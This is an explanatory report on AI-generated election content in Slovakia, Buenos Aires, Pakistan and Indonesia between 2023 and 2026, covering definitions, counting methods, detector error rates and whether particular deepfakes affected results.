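# AI-generated content in elections outside the United States and Europe, 2023 to 2026

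## What counts as AI-generated election content, and how cases are counted

AI-generated election content is text, images, audio or video that people make with artificial intelligence and that bears on an election. Nearly all of it comes from generative AI, software that learns patterns from large collections of writing, pictures or recordings and produces new material of the same kind. These tools became cheap and simple enough for the public to use in 2022 and 2023, just before a year in which 72 countries voted, according to Van Damme's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (2025). Some people forged recordings to deceive voters, but campaigns also translated speeches, fans drew heroic portraits and comedians mocked ministers. Deceptive forgeries were a small subset of the uses recorded in *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which drew on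 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, consultants and influencers, although many journalists and researchers had expected a flood of forged videos.

*Synthetic content* is text, images, audio or video that someone produces or substantially alters with AI, whether or not it deceives anyone. The National Democratic Institute's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* (2026), a guide for election observers, uses the term only for media that imitate reality. The broader definition used here also includes cartoons and written posts.

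A *deepfake* is a realistic synthetic recording or image that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Its usage varies. Daepp and colleagues found that some writers apply the word only to images made without the subject's consent, while others apply it to everything generative AI produces. Daepp and colleagues reserve it for depictions that are both hostile and covert. Van Damme excludes AI-written text because the word combines "deep learning" and "fake" and concerns impersonation. Brazil's electoral court enforces its own legal definition. One count can therefore include a candidate's authorised dub into a language she does not speak while another excludes it.

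A *cheapfake* is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing or wrongly captioning a real clip. In 2024, for example, somebody slowed down a recording of a speech by Kamala Harris, then US vice president, until she seemed to slur her words.

### How people make it

A *voice clone* is synthetic speech in the voice of a particular person. The maker uploads recordings of that person and types any text, which the software speaks in their voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with a commercial service, using two short recordings of each. Listeners who heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. When listeners heard a single clone and had to judge whether the voice was real, they identified it as fake about 60% of the time. Lavan,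 Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes of speech per person and found that clones could sound as real as human recordings after the team had removed breaths and noise from both. Most politicians have hours of speech online, far more than either study used per speaker. Language is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports voice cloning in 11 languages from a sample clip, without a transcript of the sample.

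A face swap starts with a real video of somebody else and replaces that person's face with the target's, frame by frame, keeping the original movements. The maker also needs pictures of the target. *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity* (Ranka, Surana and colleagues, 2024) described tools that had to be trained again for every new face and did badly when there were few pictures of it. Newer tools can work from one photograph.

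Fully generated video needs no footage. The maker types a description, sometimes adding a photograph as a starting point, and the model gradually turns random noise into video that matches the description. Recent models also produce sound. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a small addition that lets such a model copy a voice from a sample clip. One version imitated speakers more closely than all six rival systems in the test, though it occasionally spoke words not in the script.

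An *avatar* is a synthetic likeness that speaks for a real person, often with that person's consent. Makers usually film the person or take existing footage, then use software to match the lips to a cloned voice reading a new script. Cartoon portraits are easier to make, requiring only a photograph and a short instruction to an image generator.

An operator can give a language model a message and ask for two hundred versions of it, without needing a recording of anyone. Daepp and colleagues call the result "AIPasta", after the older practice of pasting identical text from many accounts. An influencer in India told them that varied wording matters because fact-checkers notice repeated text and expose the posts as a paid campaign.

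### Who made it, and what the audience knew

Most of this material can be sorted by who made it and whether the audience learned that AI was involved. *Disclosed use* is synthetic content presented to its audience as made with AI. The examples in the table are invented.

| Maker | Audience told | Audience not told |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | A candidate's cloned voice reads her speech in a second language, and the recording opens by explaining this | A party phones voters in its candidate's voice, with his consent, and lets them think the call is live |
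| Supporter | A fan posts a cartoon of the candidate as a superhero, with an "AI" tag | A fan posts a realistic photograph of a huge rally that never took place |
| Opponent | A comedian puts the finance minister's face on the captain of a sinking ship, under the caption "AI parody" | A rival's aide releases a cloned recording of the candidate offering a bribe |
| Foreign state | A neighbouring country's broadcaster uses a labelled AI newsreader to criticise a candidate | Three hundred accounts pose as local voters and post comments that a language model wrote |
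| Profit-seeker | A studio sells labelled AI campaign songs to any party that pays | A page invents a video of the president resigning, to earn advertising money |

Consent and disclosure are separate matters. In the campaign row, the candidate agreed to both recordings, but only one audience knew what it was hearing. AI use can also be clear without a label. Daepp and colleagues sort content by whether the AI is *obvious* or *hidden*, and a cartoonish style can make it obvious. Indian creators told them that they often chose the obvious style to lower their legal and reputational risk, and that the message still got across. Explicit labels can be rare even where many laws require them for deceptive content. In the United States, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) found no disclosure from either the candidate or the platform on any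 of 505 candidate posts on X whose images a detector had flagged as AI-made.

The best-known list of cases is the magazine *WIRED*'s collection of 78 from elections in 2024. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviews all 78 and finds no deceptive intent in 39. Campaigning was the most common purpose among those 39, and in 19 of the 22 campaigning cases the apparent aim was to improve the material. Some uses fit none of the five makers in the table. For example, Venezuelan journalists had AI avatars read news that could have exposed a human presenter to government reprisals. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) instead sorts the 2024 cases by practice, including informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, "impostering" and spoofing.

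It is often unknown who made a piece of AI-generated election content. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zürich, collected 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. According to IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), candidates and parties produced 25% of them and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. Any claim about who "mostly" uses AI in elections has to account for these unattributed cases.

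### Existence, reach, belief, votes

Suppose a recording of a candidate's cloned voice circulates before a mayoral election, and a newspaper reports that AI influenced the result. The report contains four claims that each need their own evidence: the recording existed, many people heard it, they believed it, and it changed how they voted.

To confirm that an AI-generated item exists, an investigator needs the file and some evidence that AI made it: the genuine recording that somebody altered, an admission, a marker that the AI tool left in the file, or forensic analysis. Detection software is weak evidence by itself because different tools can give conflicting answers about the same item, as the National Democratic Institute warns. Careful trackers also make mistakes. One video in the *WIRED* collection turned out to feature a hired actor.

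Measuring reach requires a count of exposures and a baseline to compare it with. Likes, shares and comments count only the people who reacted. View counts may include repeat viewings, and phone calls and private messages have no public count. The synthetic share of posts is a poor estimate of the synthetic share of views. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) measured both and found a large gap between them.

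Measuring whether people believed the content requires asking them and comparing their answers with those of similar people who never encountered it. Barrington's listeners show that a cloned voice can pass for its owner's, but not whether they would have believed what the voice told them. Kapoor and Narayanan make this distinction about a 2024 phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip a primary election. They argue that the trick worked only on someone prepared to think the president was calling them personally.

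To show an effect on votes, researchers must compare voters who encountered the content with otherwise similar voters who did not, ideally with chance deciding who saw it. They must then check whether the difference was large enough to matter against the winning margin. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) explains that this is hard outside a laboratory because people see many messages and counter-messages over time, which makes the effect of a single deepfake difficult to isolate. The National Democratic Institute wrote in January 2026 that it had not yet seen systematic AI operations that influenced an outcome, but few elections have had a study capable of detecting such influence.

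Each of the four claims depends on the one before it only when the content is meant to deceive. A cartoon may win votes from people who know it is a cartoon. A politician can also benefit from dismissing a genuine recording as AI-made, which is called the *liar's dividend*. This requires no synthetic content, only an audience that has heard enough about deepfakes to find the excuse plausible.

Timing affects how much influence a forgery can have before anyone rebuts it. Many countries have a *silence period*, the hours or days around voting when the law bans some or all campaigning. A candidate targeted by a forgery during this period may break the law by rebutting it. The *electoral authority*, the court or commission that runs elections or polices campaign rules, enforces the ban.

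### Where the numbers come from

*Prevalence* is the share of a defined body of content that is synthetic, so a prevalence figure can't be interpreted without knowing what content it covers. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that a detector flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images from US candidates' websites and X accounts. They also cite an earlier study that found a figure of roughly 12% for images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election. Both figures can be right because they cover different sets of images.

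Most published totals have no denominator. Fact-checkers' files contain items that readers send in and staff choose to investigate, which favours content that is deceptive, public and already spreading, so they rarely include labelled campaign videos. The files also depend on where fact-checkers look, and few of the people Daepp and colleagues interviewed on the defending side were active on short-video platforms. In Brazil, the fact-checking agency Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-generated political items between February and June 2026, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). Because the count included only viral items, it can't be used to estimate how much other AI-generated political content circulated or what share went viral.

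Complaints and official detections are more numerous where a statute bans campaign deepfakes and an authority pays staff to search for them. Where no rule exists, there is no violation to report. Rival parties also have their own reasons to file complaints.

Incident databases rely mainly on press reports. Walker and colleagues built theirs from English-language news sites and social media posts, then followed links from each report to find more. They began with the United States, included cheapfakes, and left out audio-only material in the first phase. A voice clone in Slovak or Bengali would have been outside that phase's scope because of its language, country and format. Databases also differ in what they count as one case. One entry in the AI Incident Database's *Information manipulation actors* listing covers at least 129 deepfake videos and images from before South Korea's 2024 legislative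 election. A single entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI-Generated Deepfakes Undermine Election Integrity Worldwide* (2024), covers the United States, Britain, India and South Africa.

The totals for 2024 therefore differ, with 78 cases in the *WIRED* collection, 133 in a list by the German Marshall Fund, which started collecting in September 2023, and 215 in the IPIE's. The IPIE (2025) tried to include every reported political use of generative AI, including voter targeting. Van Damme's report for the civil society alliance CIVICUS repeated the figure but described the 215 cases as instances of "AI-generated deepfake electoral disinformation", a much narrower category.

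Systematic samples come closest to measuring prevalence. Researchers set a rule in advance, such as collecting every image post on certain platforms that contains certain keywords in a certain week, and then classify everything that matches. The results apply only to public posts that match the chosen keywords on platforms that give researchers access. Private messages are not included unless users donate them, as WhatsApp users in India have done, and people who volunteer their group chats may differ from those who refuse.

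These sources cannot be used to rank countries. South Korea's 129 cases are suspected breaches of a new election law, while Brazil's 40 are viral items that fact-checkers selected, so the figures do not show that South Korea had three times as much synthetic content. A country may have no entries because nobody looked for cases.

### What an imperfect detector does to a count

Large samples take too long to check by hand, so researchers use detection software, which can greatly overstate prevalence when synthetic content is rare. Suppose a sample of 10,000 election images contains 100 synthetic ones, or 1%. The detector finds all 100, but it has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine images. About five-sixths of the 595 flagged images are therefore genuine, and researchers who count every flag as synthetic would report a prevalence of 5.95% instead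 of 1%.

False positives also make comparisons less reliable. If the true share of synthetic images doubles to 2%, the detector flags 200 synthetic images and 490 genuine ones, and the reported share rises only from 5.95% to 6.9%.

Researchers who know the error rates can work backwards:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (5.95% − 5%) ÷ (100% − 5%), or 1%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. A rate of 4% would give a true share of about 2%, and a rate of 6% would give a number below zero.

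Test scores can hide the problem, because developers often test on sets where half the images are fake. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of AI images in X posts about the 2024 US election, tested the language model GPT-4o as a detector on 1,200 AI-generated images and 1,200 others. It reached an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fakes found. If the errors were split evenly between the two halves, that score implies a 4% error rate, which would produce 96 correct flags and 396 false ones over the 10,000 invented images. Even with the 0.8% false-positive rate that Livernoche and colleagues measured for their detector, about half the flags in the invented sample would be wrong.

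The US campaign figures show how large this problem can be with real data. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 images, half of them labeled AI-made in an earlier study. It agreed with the labels on 78.3%, missed fakes in 16.5% and raised false alarms in 5.2%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all 340 images, and the false-alarm rate among the 170 images not labeled AI-made was about one in ten. At that rate, the detector would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if all of them were genuine, but it flagged only 6.1%. The false-alarm rate is evidently different for campaign images, and until someone measures it, the flagged images could be mostly AI-made or mostly genuine.

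Detectors also miss AI-generated content. Of 129 candidates in the same data who had reported spending money on AI tools, 48% had no flagged content, though many had bought software for phone outreach or note-taking, which leaves nothing to detect. Cropping or screenshotting an image can also get it past a detector. The best protection against detector errors is a hand-checked sample of the posts under study. Livernoche and colleagues had one for Canada, but most counts lack one.

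## Slovakia 2023 and Buenos Aires 2025: fakes released just before voting

Slovakia is in Europe, but its parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 shaped what people expected of AI in later elections on other continents. Two days before the vote, a fake recording of a leading candidate spread on social media, and the candidate lost. Journalists soon presented Slovakia as the first country where a deepfake had swung an election, and it became the standard example. In May 2025, a fake video of a former president appeared on the eve of a city election in Buenos Aires.

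The two leading parties in the Slovak race disagreed over military aid to Ukraine. Former prime minister Robert Fico's Smer, a nationalist party with left-wing economic policies, promised to end it. Michal Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia, a liberal party, wanted it to continue.

### The recording of Šimečka and Tódová

The recording lasts two minutes and 13 seconds, and the video shows only two still photographs with subtitles. The voices sound like Šimečka and Monika Tódová, who investigates corruption for the newspaper Denník N. According to the translated transcript in the International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe*, the voices discuss buying votes in Roma settlements and how to pay Tódová without anyone being able to prove a bribe. Another fake had appeared a few days earlier, with Šimečka's voice describing a plan to raise the price of beer.

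Šimečka and Denník N both said the conversation had never happened. The data analyst Josef Šlerka confirmed that the video was fake but could not tell whether its maker had used an AI dubbing tool or trained a model on the two voices (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023, *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*). Robert Barca, who checked the video for the news agency AFP, knew of no affordable and reliable detector for AI audio. He consulted specialists and pointed to passages with unnatural intonation.

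Kőváry Sólymos and the International Press Institute used timestamps to reconstruct the events of Thursday 28 September, the first day of the silence period. The times below are in Bratislava local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:43 | The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti carries a claim by Russia's foreign intelligence chief that the United States is manipulating the Slovak election in favour of Progressive Slovakia |
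| 10:04 | Somebody creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwards the video to his Telegram channel |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| 15:45 | AFP's fact-checkers start work on it |
| 15:58 | Denník N posts that the video is a hoax |
| 16:41 | The police warn of manipulated recordings connected with the election |
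| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis |

Harabin had forwarded the video from a private Telegram account, and it has not been traced any further. When Kőváry Sólymos called him, he said he did not remember sharing anything like it. The next evening he appeared on Russian state television and suggested that the election might be rigged. Daniel Milo, then head of the interior ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, suspected Russia but said he could not prove a connection between the recording and the Russian intelligence statement.

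RIA Novosti carried the intelligence chief's statement 21 minutes before anyone created the video file, so the statement cannot have been a reaction to Harabin's post. The same people could still have planned both, but the timing alone does not show that they did. Some accounts make the connection look firmer than it is, including The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), in which the journalist Ondřej Kundra wrote that the statement referred to the recording and came two hours after Harabin's post.

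About 13,000 Telegram users saw the video on Harabin's channel. It drew more views on Facebook, where Marček's posts had about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares and Barca counted more than 100,000 views in total. Barca also counted 30,000 views for one Instagram post. One person may account for several views, and the figures omit TikTok, chain emails and private messages. Tomáš Kriššák of Gerulata Technologies, a company that tracks disinformation, said hundreds of thousands of people had heard the recording, but no published count supports a figure that high.

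Researchers could see little of this traffic directly. Kőváry Sólymos searched Facebook's pages, public groups and verified profiles for posts from the last week of September that mentioned Tódová or a wiretap. She found 47, only about 20 of them about the fake. Most of the sharing happened on personal accounts, which the search tool did not cover.

### What the silence period stopped

Slovak law bans campaigning and the publication of polls in the 48 hours before a vote, and limits what the media may report. Kundra found that officials could say only that the recording concerned the chairman of one of the competing parties. The police warned Facebook users about AI-made videos and recordings in general without naming Šimečka or Tódová, so readers who had heard the recording would have had to guess that the warning referred to it.

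Some rebuttals appeared despite the ban. Denník N called the video a hoax less than four hours after Harabin posted it, and AFP published its detailed check about 33 hours before the polls opened. Facebook then labelled Marček's post as false but left it up. The state media regulator asked the large platforms to block or label the recording. TikTok acted first, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began blocking posts late that evening, but the video stayed on Telegram.

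The ban restrained the officials and newsrooms that obeyed it, but it did not stop foreign media or the people spreading the recording. On 29 September, Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) described the Šimečka recording to readers abroad, while Russian state television broadcast Harabin's suggestion of fraud. When Kőváry Sólymos asked Marček whether he saw a problem with posting a fake during the silence period, he did not answer.

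Tódová also sought a criminal investigation. In January 2024 a prosecutor refused to open one, saying there was no recognisable offence. In *Slovakia* (2023, updated March 2024), the press freedom group Women Press Freedom welcomed a later decision to investigate.

### Did the recording decide the election?

Smer won 22.9% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18%. The idea that a deepfake explained the result spread partly through headlines. The Times ran the headline *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023), but most of the people its reporter interviewed doubted it or could not say. *The Dial* ran Kundra's article under a subtitle stating that an altered video had "swung" the election, although Kundra wrote that nobody could definitively gauge the effect.

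The suspicion rested mainly on the exit polls, which had put Šimečka first. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argued in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that this reasoning overlooked Fico supporters who distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them. Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Šimečka's own party, gave the same explanation, telling *The Times* that many Smer voters expected a rigged election and thought the pollsters were part of the plot.

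An exit poll asks people how they have just voted, so if the recording turned voters against Šimečka, the poll would already reflect that. A gap between the exit poll and the count shows that the poll missed some voters or that some gave false answers, and is not evidence that anyone changed their vote.

Polls taken before the recording appeared make a better baseline, and they did not show a clear lead for Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia. For *Volebné preferencie politických strán* (2023), the polling agency Focus interviewed 1,017 people in person between 22 and 26 September and found Smer ahead of Progressive Slovakia by 18.0% to 16.6%. Smer also led three of the other five final polls, and Progressive Slovakia led the remaining two by 0.3 points. Deloy (2023), in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*, wrote that Smer won as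 pollsters had forecast, but by a larger margin.

| | Smer | Progressive Slovakia | Republika (far right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last six polls, 17–26 September | 19.7% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| Focus exit poll, 30 September | 21.9% | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| Median exit poll, 30 September | 19.1% | 20.0% | 6.1% |
| Official result | 22.9% | 18.0% | 4.8% |

Progressive Slovakia finished within half a point of its average in the final polls. Smer finished about three points above its average, and Republika almost three points below. A recording that drove voters away from Šimečka should have lowered his party's share, but these figures show no such drop. Late gains could have hidden a loss. Valášek said his party did better than its rivals among undecided voters in the last days, and according to Kundra, 30% of voters were still undecided a week before the recording appeared.

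The other possibility is that the recording prompted Šimečka's opponents to vote. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK suggested this to *The Times*. It would fit Smer's late rise, as would a shift of far-right voters to a party with a better chance of governing. Gyárfášová (2024), in *Parliamentary election in Slovakia, 30 September 2023*, thinks Smer's radicalisation may have drawn voters from the extreme right. Turnout rose from 65.8% in 2020 to 68.5%, but a polarised campaign could have caused that without the recording.

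The vote margin and the number of views limit how large an effect is plausible. Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes. Each voter who switches between the parties changes the margin by two, so the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to account for all of it. Even if each of the 130,000 views that Barca counted came from a different voter, more than half of those voters would have had to switch. If the recording only brought extra Smer voters to the polls, it would have needed to bring about 148,000.

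Much smaller effects could still have mattered. Fico formed a government with 79 of the 150 seats. Ten of those belonged to the Slovak National Party, which had cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 19,000 votes. Without that party, his coalition would probably have lacked a majority. Nobody has shown that the recording won the party those votes, but the available data are not enough to rule it out.

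De Nadal and Jančárik explain Fico's victory by attitudes that predated the recording. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half the population believed false stories about election manipulation. Many Slovaks also felt close to Russia, while support for Ukraine had weakened as people grew tired of energy problems and the arrival of refugees. Gyárfášová explains the result by domestic politics and does not mention the recording. The four parties that had governed since 2020 quarrelled through a pandemic and high inflation, and each lost more than half of its former voters.

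The same distrust makes it harder to judge the recording's effect. A survey by the Central European Digital Media Observatory, which Kőváry Sólymos cites, found that up to 54% of voters feared fraud, and Smer and Republika had both campaigned on the subject. Voters who feared fraud were ready to believe the recording, but many of them must already have intended to vote against Šimečka, so believing it would not have changed their vote. Tódová told *The Times* that her friends and readers recognised the fake while supporters of Smer and Republika thought it was real. That is her impression, and no published survey appears to have asked people whether they had heard the recording and believed it.

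De Nadal and Jančárik do not conclude that the recording was harmless, and they doubt the common argument that misinformation reaches too few people to matter. Studies of its reach often leave out countries with very low trust in news and cannot track private messages. The recording circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels. They also stress that politicians can lend a deepfake credibility by presenting it as genuine. Fico stayed silent about the recording, but other prominent figures shared it. Marček told his Facebook followers that he had no doubt it was real.

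No published study appears to have estimated the recording's effect on votes. In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi asserts that it played a key part in rousing disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis speculative because data were lacking. This is partly due to the silence period. The last pollsters finished their interviews on 26 September, so no published poll covers the two days between the recording's release and the vote. The exit polls are the only measure of opinion after the release, and both put the wrong party first.

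### The Macri video in Buenos Aires

Argentina's 2023 presidential campaign had already been full of AI-generated images. The camps of Sergio Massa, the economy minister, and Javier Milei, the libertarian who won, both published them openly. Massa's side made heroic posters of him, and Milei shared a picture of Massa as a Chinese communist leader. The poster style made it fairly plain that the images were not photographs, and neither side relied on people mistaking them for real events.

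Before the Buenos Aires city election of 18 May 2025, a fake video showed Mauricio Macri, a former president and the founder of the centre-right party PRO, announcing that his party had withdrawn its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato. It also showed him urging people to vote for La Libertad Avanza, Milei's party. Lospennato was in fact still running. Lawand (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y propaganda electoral digital*, calls the video Argentina's best-known case of electoral impersonation. It spread on X, and the city's electoral tribunal ordered the platform to remove it.

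Argentina had no law on AI in election campaigns. Lawand, who writes from the regional electoral court in São Paulo, contrasts this with Brazil, where the electoral court had banned deepfakes from campaigns in 2024 and made platforms share responsibility for them. Argentine courts had to interpret Article 140 of the National Electoral Code broadly, an older provision that makes it an offence to use deception to influence someone's vote. The National Electoral Chamber, the country's highest specialised election court, later treated the Macri video as an electoral offence.

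Such a ruling may deter future forgers, but it comes too late to help the candidate. Governments elsewhere have been quickly adopting rules to fill such gaps. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 67 new laws and policies on false or harmful online information in 2024 and 71 in 2025, up from 11 in 2016, and found that recent ones increasingly target deepfakes and election interference.

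La Libertad Avanza came first in the city with about 30% of the vote, ahead of the Peronist list with about 27% and Lospennato with about 16%. The video gave PRO voters a reason to move to the winning party, and a shift of about three points would have covered its lead over the Peronists. Judging by the margins alone, the fake could have affected who finished first more easily here than in Slovakia. But there is no published estimate of how many PRO voters saw the video, or how many believed it and switched. PRO could also have lost supporters to La Libertad Avanza without any fake, since the two parties competed for many of the same right-wing voters and Milei was by then president. The fact that his party stood to gain does not prove who made the video.

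### Late release and the time to rebut

According to Lawand, a deepfake can reach a large audience within hours, while fact-checks, complaints and removals take longer. This delay matters more close to an election, because a correction cannot influence votes already cast. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for the party Progressive Slovakia, told the International Press Institute that the damage happens in hours and the reaction takes days.

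The Slovak timestamps only partly support him. The first public denial came within four hours and a full fact-check within ten, well before voting began. Reaching the audience was harder than responding quickly. People who heard the recording on a pro-Fico Telegram channel were unlikely to read Denník N, which employed one of the two people the recording accused. Barca and his colleagues could attach a correction to a Facebook post but not to a chain email.

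The Slovak recording was also harder to disprove than the Macri video. It supposedly captured a secret conversation. Šimečka could deny it, but a guilty politician would deny it too, and it is hard to prove that a private conversation never took place. The Macri video was about whether Lospennato was still a candidate, which she or Macri could settle with a statement and any voter could check on the ballot. But the video only had to fool people until they voted. Fake videos announcing candidates' withdrawals had already circulated in Bangladesh around its January 2024 election.

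A silence period hinders some of these rebuttals more than others. Argentina also bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, but "I am still a candidate" is a short factual correction that a court or newsroom can repeat without taking sides. A party rebutting an allegation of vote-buying has to discuss the allegation, which looks much more like campaigning. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by stating that a person impersonated in a deepfake may identify and deny it during the silence period, and that officials and the media may report the denial.

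Late release also has drawbacks for the forger, because the fake has less time to spread and many voters have already decided. Marček posted the Slovak recording on Facebook, where it reached most of its known audience, less than seven hours before AFP published its check. Brazil has banned new synthetic campaign content around voting day, so officials can act against a late video without first proving it false.

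## Pakistan and Indonesia 2024: parties that used AI openly for their own leaders

Pakistan voted on 8 February 2024 and Indonesia on 14 February. Parties in both countries published synthetic content of their own leaders and, unlike the makers of the forged recordings in Slovakia and Buenos Aires, made little or no attempt to hide that it was synthetic. A Pakistani party released speeches in the cloned voice of its imprisoned founder. In Indonesia, a former general campaigned as a round-cheeked cartoon, and a party in his coalition published a video of a dead president asking for votes. Voters in both countries also heard forgeries that nobody admitted making.

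### Imran Khan's cloned voice

Imran Khan was Pakistan's prime minister from 2018 until parliament removed him in 2022. In December 2023 he had been in jail since August and was on trial for leaking classified documents, a charge he said the authorities had invented to keep him out of the election. His party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), complained that it could not hold public rallies, and on the night of 17 December it held one online.

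Imran Khan could not record a campaign speech from jail. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* reports that he sent out a shorthand script through his lawyers and that somebody expanded it in his rhetorical style. The party then used an ElevenLabs voice-cloning tool to turn the text into four minutes of speech. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that the audio accompanied an AI-generated picture of Khan that appeared to be speaking. Jibran Ilyas, the party's social media chief, publicly thanked one colleague for staying up 36 hours to finish it, another for translations and a third for getting the notes from Khan.

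The party disclosed its use of AI in the video itself. According to IBTimes UK's *Imran Khan Deploys AI Clone To Campaign From Behind Bars In Pakistan*, a caption appeared at intervals describing the sound as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". Genuine clips from his old speeches ran before and after the cloned voice, which sounded stilted.

The label "based on his notes" did not show how many of the words were Khan's. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* reported that lawyers fleshed out his shorthand, while the BBC reported, as relayed by Samaa TV, that Khan wrote the text and his lawyers approved it. The label would be true in either case, so a supporter could not find out whether Khan had chosen a particular phrase. Khan also could not easily supervise the result. McKay pointed out in *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan Uses AI Voice Clone* that ElevenLabs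 normally has a verification step for cloning a voice, which would be hard to complete from a cell.

### How many people heard it

The usual figure for the rally's audience is 4.5 million, which The Decoder's *AI steps in as Imran Khan's voice for a virtual rally* gives as viewers and McKay as views. It covers the whole five-hour stream on Facebook and YouTube, of which the cloned speech took up about four minutes. Nobody has published a count of people watching during those four minutes. Even if all 4.5 million were different registered voters, they would have made up about 3.5% of Pakistan's 128 million, and some of the audience must have been abroad.

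Internet disruption may have kept the number down. Butt (2023) reported that NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, said the disruption that night was consistent with earlier attempts to censor Khan. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world also covered the speech as a novelty and quoted from it. That coverage probably brought Khan's message to people who would never have watched a party rally, though most of those abroad could not vote.

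The party kept using the method. Fortune (2024) describes a series of AI-generated videos, starting in December, that turned Khan's notes and written scripts into speeches. After polling day, with Khan still in prison, the party released another in which his cloned voice claimed victory and thanked supporters for voting.

### The boycott forgery and the result

Just before the vote, somebody circulated audio in which Khan's voice told supporters to boycott the election. The party said it was fake. Like the Macri video in Buenos Aires, the audio seems to have been meant to keep supporters from voting for their own party.

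PTI's own use of voice clones made this forgery harder to judge by ear, because the authorised speeches were synthetic too. Even a perfect AI detector would have flagged both. Supporters had to check whether the party had published the clip on its official accounts, which became harder on polling day, when the government suspended mobile phone service across the country.

Candidates backed by PTI won about 93 of the 266 directly elected seats, more than any party. They ran as independents because the courts had upheld a decision to deprive PTI of its ballot symbol, a cricket bat, and voters had to learn a different symbol for each candidate. The next two parties won 75 and 54 seats and formed a government without PTI, which accused officials of rigging the count.

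It is hard to separate the clones' effect on the vote from other causes. Khan was already the country's most popular politician according to many polls. Courts convicted him in three separate cases in the ten days before the vote, which may have angered his supporters into turning out. PTI also built online tools that told voters which symbol belonged to its local candidate, and these may have mattered more than any speech. Those who watched the party's five-hour rally were mostly supporters already. The party also disputes the official count, so the election result itself is uncertain.

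It is also hard to tell from the result whether the boycott forgery worked. PTI's strong showing does not prove that it failed, because the party might have done better without it. Turnout fell from about 52% in 2018 to about 48%, but the phone shutdown, fear of violence and the belief that the outcome was fixed could all explain the drop.

An experiment could have separated some of these explanations by randomly assigning people to hear the cloned speech, read the same words or see nothing. Nobody appears to have run one in Pakistan. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) collects randomised trials of AI-generated political messages, but these focused on voters in the United States and Britain, who read articles or short texts or talked to chatbots. They help little in estimating what it meant to a PTI supporter to hear an imprisoned leader's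 voice.

### Prabowo as a cartoon, and Suharto revived

Prabowo Subianto campaigned as a stern nationalist in Indonesia's 2014 and 2019 presidential elections and lost both. The army had discharged him in 1998 over the abduction of democracy activists, for which he has never stood trial. For the 2024 election, his campaign presented him as *gemoy*, slang for cute and cuddly. Its emblem was an AI-generated cartoon portrait that gave the 72-year-old large eyes and chubby cheeks. The campaign put it on billboards, clothing and social media, often beside a matching cartoon of his running mate, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the son of President Joko Widodo. About half of the 205 million registered voters were under 40, and many were too young to remember 1998.

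A website let supporters generate cartoon pictures of themselves with the two candidates. Supporters then had something personal to share, so the campaign no longer had to make or distribute every image itself. The cartoons were unlikely to be mistaken for photographs, even without a label.

The campaign also used AI-generated children in an advertisement for its promise of free school meals and milk. Indonesian election law forbids campaigns to involve citizens who cannot vote, which covers most people under 17. With AI-generated children, the campaign could show children enjoying its policy without using real ones.

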